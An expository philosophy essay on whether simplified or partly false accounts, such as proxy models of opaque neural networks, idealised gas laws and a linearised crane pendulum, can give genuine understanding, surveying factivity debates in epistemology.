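# Can a simplified, partly false account of a neural network give understanding of how it works?

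## Two kinds of understanding and the problem of opaque networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by an automatic training procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Some neural networks diagnose skin cancer from photographs. Suppose one labels a picture of a mole "melanoma". A dermatologist can ask why the picture got that label. She can also ask how the network works, meaning what it computes between picture and label and how the stages of that computation depend on one another. A good answer to the first question would give her explanatory understanding, or understanding-why, which is understanding why a particular thing is so. A good answer to the second would give her objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole system or subject matter.

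In one sense the full answer to both questions is already available, since anyone with access to the network can read every number in it, but nobody could take that answer in. The accounts that people can take in leave much out and get some of the rest wrong. Whether such an account can still give understanding depends on what understanding is and how much of the account must be true, and philosophers disagree about both.

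### Parts, dependence and grasp

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, Jonathan Kvanvig identifies objectual understanding by grammar, finding it wherever "understanding" takes an object or subject matter, as in understanding politics or the presidency. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, collects several definitions that instead describe what the understanding consists of. Linda Zagzebski holds that it involves grasping how parts relate to other parts and perhaps to the whole. Stephen Grimm describes the thing understood as a system or structure whose elements depend on one another in various ways, and John Greco calls objectual understanding "knowledge of a system of dependence relations".

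Greco's wording implies that understanding is a kind of knowledge. People can know only what is true, so on his view no falsehood can be part of understanding. Kvanvig and Zagzebski deny that understanding is a kind of knowledge, so they can still ask how much truth it needs.

Philosophers also disagree about whether these are really two kinds of understanding. Páez, following Grimm, treats understanding-why as objectual understanding on a small scale. He imagines a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about the mechanism. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he cannot work out what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if there were an eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883. To do so he would need some understanding of the atmosphere as a whole. If Páez is right, the dermatologist cannot understand why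 her picture got its label without understanding something of the network. Baumberger argues in *Types of Understanding* (2011) that neither kind reduces to the other. The Krakatoa example shows only that understanding-why often draws on objectual understanding, which could be true even if the two were different states.

The man in the example has the right fact but cannot do anything with it. Philosophers usually say that he fails to grasp it, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes many of them for leaving "grasp" as a metaphor. Grasping is most often explained as an ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Grimm compares what they have in mind to a map of variables joined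 by arrows. Someone who grasps the map can change the value at one point and follow the consequences along the arrows. For the dermatologist, the corresponding what-if questions are about the picture (would the label change if the mole had a smoother edge?) and the inside of the network (would it change if this group of units had no effect?).

Some philosophers doubt that abilities are central to understanding. Kareem Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but thinks they are nothing special, since ordinary scientific testing requires the same ones. Christoph Kelp imagines an all-knowing being who never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Such a being seems to understand everything without exercising any ability. A defender of abilities can reply that knowing every proposition is not enough for understanding, so the case will persuade only those who already doubt the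 view. For people, who have limited memories and must work things out, success with new what-if questions remains the best evidence that they have grasped an account rather than just memorised it.

### Understanding by degrees

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, gives a fuller account of understanding that includes grasp. He uses Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, in which a philosopher replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose, and judges the new concept by both its usefulness and its likeness to the old. Baumberger's purpose is to make sense of what science achieves. His explication has one necessary condition, that the person commits herself sufficiently to a theory of the subject, where "theory" also covers models, diagrams and historical narratives. Beyond that, three things improve her understanding: a better grasp of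 the theory, a closer fit between the theory and the facts, and a stronger justification for committing herself to it.

Commitment to a theory means accepting it for purposes such as prediction and explanation, and being disposed to use it. It does not require belief, and stronger commitment does not improve understanding. Baumberger discusses a scientist who builds a correct model of the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. After falling victim to a cover-up, the scientist gives explanations based on his model a probability of about 30 per cent. In Baumberger's view, the model makes the explosion understandable, but not to this scientist, who has stopped using it.

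Grasp ranges from being able to follow someone else's explanation and put it in one's own words to being able to apply the theory to new cases and estimate what would change if some component were different, without running the whole calculation. A theory fits the facts to the extent that it resembles its target in the respects that matter for the purpose at hand, so an idealised model (one that misrepresents its target on purpose, in a way that helps people understand it) can still fit well. Justification includes how far the person can judge the theory's merits herself. If two climate scientists use the same model equally well, but one can check its accuracy while the other relies on her colleagues' word, the first has the better understanding.

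Baumberger also distinguishes fit with the facts from success in prediction. A climate model that represents clouds more faithfully may perform worse overall because its treatment of humidity or aerosols is biased. He thinks a scientist who uses this model understands the climate better than before, as long as the model still performs reasonably well.

Improving an account on one dimension can worsen it on another. Adding processes to a climate model improves its fit but eventually makes the model too complex to understand. Baumberger offers no rule for weighing the dimensions against each other. He reports a reviewer's objection that, if one person has the better grasp and another the better-fitting theory, the explication does not settle which of them understands more. He answers that intuitive judgement in context can settle it. That may be enough for climate science, where experts share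 a sense of what matters. It helps less with neural networks, because simplifying an account of a network gives up fit to gain grasp, and people disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

### Factivity and the three things its denial can mean

A state is factive if one can be in it only when what it represents is true. Knowledge is the standard example, and most philosophers think that understanding why something happened is another. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man plainly does not understand why his house burned down. Páez replies that an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, can surely come to understand why the bridge fell. The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the man is wrong about the cause itself, while the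 engineer may be right about the cause and wrong only in the theory used to calculate it.

Views of objectual understanding differ in how much truth they require. If every belief about the subject had to be true, an expert who was wrong about one minor detail would not understand her field. If none had to be true, a coherent delusion could count as understanding. Kvanvig takes a middle position, moderate factivity, on which the central claims behind an understanding must be true but peripheral ones may be false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has said exactly what makes a claim central, and the view implies that a single false central belief destroys someone's understanding of a large subject even if everything else she believes about it is true. Catherine Elgin, the best-known defender of useful falsehoods, thinks that someone can have some understanding even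 if her central beliefs are false. *Non-Factive Understanding* (Doyle, Egan and colleagues, 2018) divides the debate into non-factivists, who hold that radical departures from the truth are not always barriers to understanding, and quasi-factivists, who disagree.

Someone who calls understanding "non-factive" may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the others. The claims are easiest to tell apart by distinguishing vehicle from content. Greco separates the thing understood, or target, from its representation, or vehicle. For example, people ordinarily use a map of Midtown Manhattan to understand the streets, not the map itself. The content is what the person takes to be true of the target.

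- **The vehicle is false.** An underground railway map distorts the distances between stations. A passenger who knows this, and takes from the map only the order of the stations and the places to change trains, has a false vehicle and a true content.
- **The content is false.** Another passenger believes that two stations are as close together as they look on the map. She is mistaken about the railway itself.
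- **The person accepts the model without believing it.** The philosopher L. J. Cohen defined acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise, whether or not one feels it to be true. A chemist can accept the ideal gas law, which ignores long-range forces between molecules, and calculate with it while knowing that no real gas is like that.

Understanding conflicts with factivity only if its content is false. Pritchard relies on this point when he argues that a scientist who uses the ideal gas law need not come to believe anything false. A scientist who took the law as literally true would seem to understand gases less well. So the widespread use of false models in science does not by itself show that understanding does not require truth. Strictly non-factive understanding would rest on falsehoods and would not improve if more accurate claims replaced them.

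### Why reading the weights is not enough

The network in the opening example is a deep neural network, which means that its units stand in many successive layers. The input layer holds the picture as numbers, and the output layer gives the label. In between, each unit takes the values of units in the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation:

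a_j = f(Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j)

where a_i is the activation of unit i in the earlier layer, w_ij the weight on its connection to unit j, b_j the constant and f the function, which in many networks just turns negative sums into zero. During training the computer adjusts the weights and constants, over many labelled pictures, so that the outputs come closer to the correct labels. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from picture to picture. Each step is school arithmetic, but if every unit in one layer of a thousand connects to every unit in the next layer of a thousand, there are a million weights between those two layers alone.

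Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, explain that scientists who know all these numbers may still not understand the network, because its units interact in such complex ways that the scientists cannot easily match the units' activity to features they recognise in the data. They also draw on Paul Humphreys, who calls a computation epistemically opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a person to follow in reasonable time. These are separate obstacles, since a very patient reader could in principle get through every multiplication and still have no idea what any of it had to do with moles. In Baumberger's terms, the complete list of weights and activations fits the facts perfectly but gives its reader almost no grasp of the network. An opaque model, then, is a trained system whose workings people cannot follow, even if they can read every number in it.

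Páez goes further and says that we cannot obtain a true explanation of a particular output from an opaque network, partly because chance affects data selection, training and evaluation. Chance in training helps explain why a network has the weights it does, but once trained, an ordinary image classifier performs the same arithmetic on the same picture every time. Adrian Erasmus and colleagues, whose work Beisbart and Räz discuss, take the opposite view. They argue that a network is a causal system, so a causal explanation of its output exists but is too complex to understand. Beisbart and Räz object that computer scientists want to understand the algorithm, not to interpret an explanation they already have. That is a fair description of researchers' aims, but Erasmus and colleagues still seem to locate the difficulty better than Páez does, since we lack an explanation that a person could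 use.

Opacity matters less to someone who wants to use a network to understand the world than to someone who wants to understand the network itself. Baumberger similarly distinguishes understanding climate change from understanding a climate model. Beisbart and Räz report a case study in which Emily Sullivan argues that a network trained to identify melanoma can improve scientists' understanding of melanoma even though they know little about how the network works. She thinks their understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model relates to the disease. She may well be right about melanoma, but her argument doesn't answer the dermatologist's question about how the network gets from picture to label.

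### Simpler models as stand-ins

A common response to opacity is to build a proxy model, a simpler model that approximates the opaque one. It might be a short decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, or a formula that adds up a few weighted features. Many proxies hold only for a limited range of inputs. The LIME technique, for example, makes small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and summarises the pattern without examining the network's internal computation. Páez argues that proxy models are the best available route to objectual understanding of an opaque network.

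Researchers can judge a proxy by its fidelity and its mechanistic faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's. A decision tree that gives the same label as the network for 95 of 100 pictures has a fidelity of 95 per cent on those pictures. Mechanistic faithfulness is how far the parts and steps in an account correspond to those the network uses to compute its output. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, one program may alphabetize names by inserting each into its place and another by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists, yet both produce the same output for any list. To find out whether an account is faithful, researchers have to look inside the network, for instance by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as the account predicts.

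A proxy is almost always false, so what its user can understand from it depends on how she interprets it. Suppose the dermatologist has a decision tree that sorts pictures by the colour of the mole and then by its edge. If she treats the tree as a rough summary of which pictures get which labels, and knows where the summary is wrong, she need not believe anything false, but she understands only the network's outward behaviour. If she takes the tree's steps for stages in the network's own computation, she has a view about how the network works, but the tree's fidelity doesn't show that this view is true.

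## Arguments over whether understanding requires truth

Someone who learns about a neural network from a decision tree that approximates it, or about a gas from an idealised model, starts from something false. Philosophers who think understanding is factive say the learner understands only to the extent that she ends up with truths. Non-factivists say a falsehood can sometimes aid understanding at least as well as the truth would.

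### Why truth seems to matter

The simplest argument that understanding requires truth is Pritchard's example of a man who blames vandals for an electrical fire. Even if his story were coherent and had some evidence behind it, he would not understand why the fire happened. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lynne Rudder Baker has proposed a looser account, in which understanding why something happened means knowing what happened and making reasonable sense of it. The encyclopedia's test case is a self-proclaimed psychic who sees someone trip and believes that he caused the fall. His family and friends humour him, so he has some reason to trust his powers. He has made sense of the fall by his own standards, but few people would say that he understands it.

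People also treat the facts as relevant when they argue about whether someone understands a subject. In *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, Carter and Gordon (2016) imagine someone who claims that a friend understands quantum mechanics, and a critic who replies that the friend's books were shams full of false information. If understanding required no truth at all, the critic's reply would be irrelevant. Similarly, a student who gets a bad grade may say that she thought she understood the subject but now sees that she didn't.

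These judgements require some truth but not complete truth, so they are compatible with Kvanvig's moderate factivity. Doyle and colleagues object, however, that without a way to decide which claims are central, a defender can call any inconvenient idealisation peripheral, so nothing could count against the view.

*Elgin on understanding* (Gordon, 2019) defines a belief as central to someone's understanding if being wrong about it would make her much less reliable in predicting and reasoning about the subject. A person who thinks that Socialist Realism began in Russia in 1931, when it began in 1932, can still reason well about modern Russian history. But a person who wrongly thinks that a relative committed a series of murders will also be wrong about his character, his motives and much else, because many of her other beliefs about him depend on that one.

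Gordon's definition makes moderate factivity easier to test, but a non-factivist may be able to accept the resulting view and give up very little. The definition treats a falsehood as peripheral if it does little harm to prediction and inference. The idealisations that philosophers argue about do little such harm, at least within their proper range, so they count as peripheral even though whole derivations depend on them.

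### Felicitous falsehoods

Elgin begins the case against moderate factivity with examples from learners and the history of science. A child who thinks humans descended from apes is strictly wrong, since Elgin says the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes was not an ape. But the child still has some grasp of evolution. Copernicus believed that the earth travels round the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and later astronomers gave up the idea of absolute space that both men relied on. Elgin thinks each step improved people's understanding of the planets, although nobody claims that science has reached the whole truth about them.

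Gordon replies that Copernicus did not understand the cosmos, which no one understands today either, but did understand how the earth and the sun are related. His mistake about the sun's absolute location was not central to that. This reply deals with the error about absolute space but not with the circular orbit, which is a false claim about precisely the relation between the earth and the sun. Gordon could narrow the subject again, to which body goes round the other. But if defenders of factivity may keep narrowing the subject until only true beliefs are left, no historical example can count against them.

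Idealised models give Elgin a better argument, because scientists who use them know that they are false. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) calls a model a felicitous falsehood when its inaccuracy helps people see something about the target that they would otherwise miss. One of her examples, taken from Robert Batterman and Angela Potochnik, is water dripping from a tap. Nobody knows how to solve the full equations of fluid flow for this case. But just before a drop breaks off, the thread of water is much longer than it is wide, so physicists can treat it as a vertical line and ignore gravity. That leaves a one-dimensional problem they can solve, and the solution explains why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point.

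Potochnik thinks that scientists need such idealisations because nature is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks that even for someone who could do the full calculation, the details of each case would hide the pattern that the cases share. She makes the same point about the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations describing how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. The model applies to cheetahs and gazelles, starfish and molluscs, and predatory lenders and their borrowers. A detailed account of how cheetahs and gazelles reproduce would explain more about those two species, but it would not show that the same pattern appears in animals that reproduce quite differently.

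In a conference abstract, *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin adds that even an omniscient God who wanted to understand such patterns would do well to use idealised models. Her examples support only the weaker claim that, for people, a more accurate account of one case can be a worse account of what many cases have in common. An omniscient being would already know that the pattern holds for all these pairs, which is a truth about them.

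Elgin therefore judges a model by its purpose. She calls a model "true enough", which is also the title of her 2017 book, if its departures from the truth make no difference to what its user is trying to understand. An economist can explain overall car sales by treating every buyer as perfectly rational, because individual quirks cancel out. A psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars cannot use the same model, because it leaves out what she is studying. The user's purpose determines which errors matter, but the conclusions the user draws from the model must still hold when applied to the target.

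Henk de Regt gives truth a smaller role. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), he argues that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how it will behave. Scientists must therefore find the theory intelligible, but it need not be true. This view explains how idealised models can give understanding, but it seems too permissive about theories like Ptolemy's, which let astronomers predict the positions of planets but were wrong about how the planets moved.

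### The parity condition and the ideal gas law

Copernicus's circles gave people some understanding of the planets, but Kepler's ellipses gave them more. If all useful falsehoods were like this, a factivist could still say that understanding improves as it gets closer to the truth. Doyle and colleagues therefore define non-factivism in a way that excludes such cases. They claim that there is at least one proposition p and one object of understanding x such that:

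1. p is false;
2. accepting p gives understanding of x;
3. neither dropping p nor accepting something more accurate in its place would give better understanding of x.

They call the last clause the parity condition, because the falsehood only has to do as well as the truth, not better. Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, puts the rest of the definition into logical notation:

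∃p ∃x (¬T(p) ∧ A(p) ∧ U(x, p))

Here T(p) means that p is true, A(p) means that someone accepts p, and U(x, p) means that p gives understanding of x. The thesis is only that such a p exists, so one good example would establish it. Quasi-factivists must hold that whenever a falsehood gives understanding, dropping it or replacing it with something more accurate would give more understanding.

Doyle and colleagues use the example of the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas of N particles, where k is a constant. Elgin often writes as if the law were the falsehood through which scientists understand gases. Doyle and colleagues point out that the law does not describe molecules. On their account, the law is what physicists want to understand, and they introduce the falsehood when they derive it.

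The derivation starts from the partition function, a sum over every state the gas could be in, which gives less weight to states with a higher energy E:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

In a real gas the energy of each particle depends on where all the others are, which makes the sum extremely complicated. If the particles don't interact, it splits into N identical factors, one for each particle. The number of states open to a single particle is proportional to the volume, so

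Z = V^N f(T)^N / N!

where f(T) depends only on temperature. The pressure equals kT multiplied by the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. The only part of ln Z that involves the volume is N ln V, and its rate of change is N/V. So P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law.

The assumption that gas particles never interact is false of every gas. It also conflicts with the rest of the derivation, since a gas whose particles never interacted could not reach equilibrium and so would not have a well-defined temperature or pressure. Yet the derivation needs this assumption to go beyond the first formula.

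Doyle and colleagues list four benefits of the assumption: it makes the calculation manageable, shows vividly that interactions are irrelevant to the law, forms part of an explanation of the law, and helps physicists build models of other systems. For instance, physicists who treat liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting particles predict that it will change into a new phase at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. They are right that there is a new phase, though helium becomes a superfluid at 2.17 degrees.

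Greco replies that the assumption that gas particles do not interact is approximately true, and that this is enough, just as people accept "it is three o'clock" when the time is 3:01. Doyle and colleagues answer that the assumption isn't close to the truth in any clear sense, since more than a few particles in a gas interact. But an obvious measure is how much the interactions contribute to the pressure, and in a thin gas they contribute very little. Doyle and colleagues have a better answer, which is that an approximate truth is still false, and Greco has not argued that physicists would understand the law better if they replaced the assumption with something exact.

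Moti Mizrahi appeals to a more accurate equation, the van der Waals equation:

(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

In the van der Waals equation, the term with a accounts for the attraction between molecules and the term with b for their size. The equation works over a wider range of temperatures and pressures than the ideal gas law, and it explains why real gases depart from that law. Doyle and colleagues object that Mizrahi has changed the subject, because an account of the van der Waals equation is not an account of why the ideal gas law holds. They are right if we want to understand the law, but the van der Waals equation is better for understanding how gases behave. Whether a falsehood satisfies the parity condition therefore depends partly on how we describe the thing understood.

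The most serious challenge comes from the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B represents interactions between pairs of particles, C interactions between triplets, and so on. At low density and high temperature, every term after the 1 becomes very small, which leaves the ideal gas law. A physicist who derives the law this way never assumes that particles don't interact, and she also learns why that assumption works for other people under these conditions.

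Doyle and colleagues reply that this derivation also needs an idealisation, in which the volume and the number of particles both grow to infinity while their ratio stays fixed. They acknowledge that John Norton doesn't count this as an idealisation. Either way, it doesn't seem to support their example. If the ratio stays fixed, so does the density, and the interaction terms are small because the density is low. A physicist can truthfully say that in a real, finite, thin gas the interactions contribute little and the law holds approximately.

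They also argue that the virial derivation gives no better understanding overall. It explains why interactions are irrelevant, but the idealised derivation shows more clearly that they are, and with a much easier calculation. Elgin offers a reason to think this clarity matters, borrowing Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should not give more information than the purpose requires, because listeners will assume that the extra is significant. Someone who meets the whole virial expansion may likewise look for significance in terms that make no relevant difference.

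This would be convincing if a person had to choose one derivation and never see the other. But a physicist who knows the virial expansion can also set B, C and the rest to zero whenever she wants a simpler calculation. She has everything the idealised derivation offers, and she also knows why it works. The parity condition is more plausible for someone who can't follow the more accurate derivation, just as nobody can follow the full list of a large network's weights. Such a person would lose understanding if the truth replaced the falsehood. The gas law example therefore makes a better case for non-factivism about people with limited abilities than for non-factivism about understanding in general.

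### Whether the falsehood is part of what one understands

Insa Lawler agrees with Elgin that some falsehoods help scientists because of the way they are false. But in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, Lawler (2019) denies that these falsehoods are part of the content of anyone's understanding. Scientists extract truths from a false model, and in her view only those truths make up the content. Taylor illustrates the idea with a model of crows that drop whelks, a kind of sea snail. The model includes the false assumption that crows only fly horizontally. A biologist who uses it well concludes that natural selection tends to favour crows that get the most energy from their foraging, but draws no conclusion about the angle at which crows fly.

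Lawler can accept everything that Doyle and colleagues say about the ideal gas law and still be a factivist, because her claim is about the content of understanding and not the means of reaching it, which is what the parity condition concerns. Doyle and colleagues themselves describe falsehoods as a means to understanding, and argue that their thesis is compatible with the view that true belief is the only fundamental good in inquiry.

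Elgin's view is also close to Lawler's. She compares a model to a paint sample, which draws attention to only some of its features. A diagram of the earth's orbit usually shows a long, narrow ellipse, although the real orbit is nearly a circle. A reader who knows how to interpret the diagram concludes only that the orbit is an ellipse, which is true. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that this is the best way to read Elgin in general, with falsehoods valuable only as instruments.

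The two views are hard to separate with a practical test. Suppose one student can reason with the ideal gas model and another has memorised every truth anyone has extracted from it. Elgin would say the first student understands gases better, because she thinks understanding includes knowing how to use the model. Lawler could agree, adding only that the student's skill affects how well he grasps the content, not what the content is.

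The views might lead to different conclusions if a model helped people understand something they couldn't state literally. Elgin thinks that this happens. Before Newton, nobody had a word for what a falling apple, the tides and the moon's orbit have in common, but someone could have said that it was as if the moon were falling. Elgin can say that this "as if" description is part of the person's understanding. Lawler would have to say that the person had grasped a truth without having the words for it, which isn't obviously wrong.

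On Lawler's view, the user of a model has to work out which of its claims to keep. Taylor thinks this causes trouble when experts disagree about which parts of an explanation are idealised. If some biologists thought that crows really do fly only horizontally, they and their colleagues would disagree about what the whelk model had helped them understand. He believes cognitive science is in this position, and provisionally concludes that whether an explanation of cognition is true or false is irrelevant to whether it gives understanding. That doesn't follow, because even if disagreement about which parts of an explanation are true may leave us unsure what a person understands, her understanding could still depend on truth. Taylor's worry still applies to neural networks. Physicists know that gas molecules interact, but researchers with a simplified account of a network often don't know which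 parts of it are false.

### Whether understanding needs belief

Physicists accept the assumptions of the ideal gas model without believing them. Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher raises the further question of whether understanding requires believing the conclusions. The teacher, Stella, believes on religious faith that evolutionary theory is false, but she teaches it to her fourth-grade class because she recognises that the evidence overwhelmingly supports it. Lackey used the example to argue that pupils can learn something from a teacher who doesn't know it herself. In Carter and Gordon's version, Stella is a university professor who reads the latest journals and teaches advanced seminars on evolution, and her colleagues admire her grasp of how the theory fits together.

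Carter and Gordon say that this Stella doesn't understand evolution, because she has a false central belief, that modern humans did not evolve from *Homo erectus*. They acknowledge that this will persuade only people who already accept moderate factivity, so they also draw on Alison Hills's account of understanding-why. Hills thinks that a person who understands why something is so must be able to explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusion from the reasons for it. Stella can give the explanation, but she concludes that God created modern humans when she considers the facts about them. Everything new that she learns from the theory takes the form "according to evolutionary theory, X", and in nearly every case she believes that X is false.

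Carter and Gordon say something similar about false theories. In their example, Helena, a student who has mastered Ptolemy's astronomy, understands it only if she believes it is false, because her beliefs are then true ones of the form "according to Ptolemy, the sun revolves around the earth". This implies that Ptolemy, who believed his theory, didn't understand it. It is more natural to say that he understood the theory very well but misunderstood the planets. Similarly, we can say that Stella understands evolutionary theory but may not understand how humans came to exist.

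In her later article, Gordon is less sure that Stella lacks understanding, and she is not satisfied with this distinction either. Someone can understand astrology as a doctrine without believing it, but astrology has no connection with reality. Stella seems to be in a better position in that the theory she has mastered is well supported.

Gordon uses Stella to test Elgin's view that to understand a topic one must endorse the relevant body of information. The view works well in some cases. If you invent a story about why your friend is afraid of water, and it happens to be true, you don't understand his fear as long as you regard the story as make-believe. Stella doesn't endorse evolution either, yet Gordon finds it plausible that she understands it. Elgin could answer that endorsement only requires acceptance, and that Stella accepts evolution when she teaches. Gordon doubts that reasoning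 from a theory only in the classroom is enough. She compares Stella to someone who believes that his mother loves him, but believes it only while he is talking to his therapist.

The physicist rejects an assumption in her model but stands by her conclusions about gases, whereas Stella rejects the conclusions in her case. Baumberger's *Challenger* scientist, who stops trusting his own correct model of the explosion, is in much the same position as Stella. These cases suggest that a person can understand something through a model she doesn't believe, but that to understand the world and not just a theory, she must be committed to what she concludes from the model.

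### Whether there are two kinds of understanding

The house fire and the gas law derivation, which concerns why a law holds, are cases of understanding-why. The Copernicus and Stella cases involve objectual understanding. Whether lessons from one pair apply to the other depends on how the two kinds of understanding are related.

Kvanvig has argued that objectual understanding can't be reduced to explanation. Chance processes make this plausible. Suppose that nothing determines when a radioactive atom will decay. A physicist may understand the atom as well as anyone could, although there is no explanation of why it decayed at noon and not a minute later. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, argues that Kvanvig fails to establish his claim and proposes a way to reduce objectual understanding to explanatory understanding. This fits his more general view, defended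 in *EMU Defended*, that a theory of scientific understanding would add nothing to a good theory of how we know scientific explanations. A defender of the reduction could say that the physicist understands why the atom has a certain chance of decaying in the next minute, and why nobody can explain the exact time. Perhaps her understanding of the atom consists entirely of understanding why such facts hold.

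Grimm, whose view Páez adopts, instead treats understanding why something happened as understanding a small system. To understand why a house burned down, for example, is to understand that the fire depended on a spark and the spark on a damaged wire. Grimm originally said that we grasp causes in such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person can understand chemistry without caring about "the cause of chemistry". Grimm is willing to include other kinds of dependence, such as the way a whole depends on its parts. That would cover engines and neural networks well, but the encyclopedia expresses doubt that it explains what it is to understand a subject like mathematics.

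Victor Gijsbers denies that all understanding comes from explanation. He thinks that a biology that only classified organisms, without explaining anything about them, would still give us understanding, because it would show us how organisms are related in kind. Such a biology would be more than a filing system, since a person who learns that whales are mammals can work out that they breathe air and suckle their young. But she can't work out from the classification alone what would happen to a whale if some part of it were different.

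If Khalifa is right, the main question about factivity is whether an explanation can have false parts. Understanding a subject would mean understanding why many separate things are so, and a person who got a few of these explanations wrong would still understand the rest. This is roughly the result Kvanvig wanted from moderate factivity, but it doesn't require a separate account of which beliefs are central.

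If Grimm is right, the same standard applies to a house fire and to the whole of biology, and understanding-why only looks stricter because its systems are so small. An explanation of the fire contains only a few claims, so nearly all of them are central. If Kvanvig is right that understanding-why and objectual understanding are separate kinds, we can't use the house fire to judge how much truth objectual understanding needs, or the gas law derivation to show that it tolerates falsehoods.

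On Gijsbers's view, understanding also depends on truth because it can come from classifying things correctly. A rough classification need not be false, but one that groups whales with fish will lead people to false conclusions about how whales breathe. A correct classification gives understanding even to someone who can't explain anything. For example, a researcher who sorted a network's mistakes into their real kinds could understand the network a little better without knowing how it computes any of its outputs.

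## How engineers understand a system through a simplified model

Engineers routinely use false models and usually find out when one fails, so their work is useful for seeing how much a person can learn about a system from a model that misdescribes it. A physicist deriving the gas law wants to explain a general pattern, but an engineer usually has to predict, change or diagnose one particular system.

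### A load on a crane

Suppose a load hangs from a crane's trolley on a 10-metre cable and swings from side to side. If θ is the angle between the cable and the vertical, Newton's laws give

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

where L is the length of the cable and g, about 9.81 metres per second squared, is the acceleration due to gravity. The load's mass doesn't appear, because gravity pulls harder on a heavier load but the load is also harder to move. The exact solution of this equation is awkward to work with, so engineers usually replace sin θ with θ itself, measured in radians. This gives them the linear pendulum, which takes the same time over every complete swing there and back:

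T = 2π√(L/g)

For a 10-metre cable, this period is about 6.34 seconds.

At 10 degrees, θ is 0.175 and sin θ is 0.174, so replacing sin θ with θ hardly matters. At 90 degrees, θ is 1.57 and sin θ is only 1. Because θ is always larger than sin θ, the pull back towards the middle is too strong in the linear model, and the period is always too short. The size of the error depends on how far the load swings.

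| Widest angle from the vertical | Period in the linear model | Period from the full equation | True period longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 6.34 s | 6.36 s | 0.2% |
| 45° | 6.34 s | 6.60 s | 4% |
| 90° | 6.34 s | 7.49 s | 18% |

An engineer can use the linear model to predict that a load twice as heavy will swing at the same rate, and that shortening the cable to 2.5 metres will halve the period. She can also work out how to move the load without leaving it swinging. If the trolley speeds up steadily for exactly one period, the load lags behind, swings forward again, and is hanging still beneath the trolley when the acceleration stops. If the trolley speeds up for only half a period, the acceleration stops when the load is furthest behind, which leaves it swinging as widely as possible. At an acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, the load then swings about 2.3 degrees to each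 side.

The model also helps with diagnosis. If a gently swinging load takes 6.60 seconds instead of 6.34, the engineer can use the formula to calculate that the pendulum is about 10.8 metres long. Perhaps the load's centre of gravity is 80 centimetres below the hook. But the table shows that a load on a 10-metre cable also takes 6.60 seconds if it swings out to 45 degrees. An engineer who thought the linear formula was exact would mistake the effect of this wider swing for 80 centimetres of extra length.

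The model is much worse for some other questions. Even an error of 0.2 per cent adds up. After about 260 undamped swings of 10 degrees, the model would put the load on the wrong side of the crane. At 45 degrees, this would take only 12 or 13 swings. The model also can't show whether the cable will break, because it treats the tension as constant and equal to the load's weight. The actual tension is nearly 1.6 times the weight at the bottom of a 45-degree swing and three times the weight at the bottom of a 90-degree swing.

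The linear model also omits one of the pendulum's two equilibria. Sin θ is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees, so the full equation allows a pendulum on a rigid rod to balance upright, although the slightest push will topple it. In the linear equation, the pendulum can rest only at the bottom. The omission doesn't matter for a crane, since a cable can't hold a load up from below, but it would matter a great deal to someone designing a self-balancing scooter.

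### What makes the false model serviceable

The engineer can rely on the linear pendulum because of three things she knows about it:

- She knows its domain, which for timing a few swings is roughly the angles below 20 degrees.
- She knows the size and direction of its error. If she needs the period at 45 degrees, she can add 4 per cent to the model's figure.
- She knows that it keeps the factors that make a difference to her question. The period of a small swing depends on the cable's length and on gravity, and both are in the formula.

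Whether a model meets these conditions depends on the question, as does whether it is "true enough" in Elgin's sense. The linear pendulum keeps what matters to the timing of a small swing but leaves out what matters to the strength of the cable. The conditions also concern what the engineer knows, because she has to decide when to trust the model, and a model could be true enough for some purpose without anyone being able to tell. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, whom Páez quotes, make a similar point about the proxy models that people use to explain opaque systems. They say that a user who doesn't know where a proxy is reliable may be misled by it. Whether anyone knows this about a proxy for a neural network is a separate question.

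In the crane case, the engineer gets all three pieces of knowledge by comparing the linear model with a better theory. She could learn some of it by timing real loads, but only for the cables and angles she tried. From the full equation, she can calculate the error at every angle and see that, for swings of any given width, the period is exactly proportional to √(L/g). If she makes the cable four times as long, the period doubles even at 90 degrees, where the linear model's figure for the period is badly wrong. So she knows which of the model's implications hold outside its usual domain.

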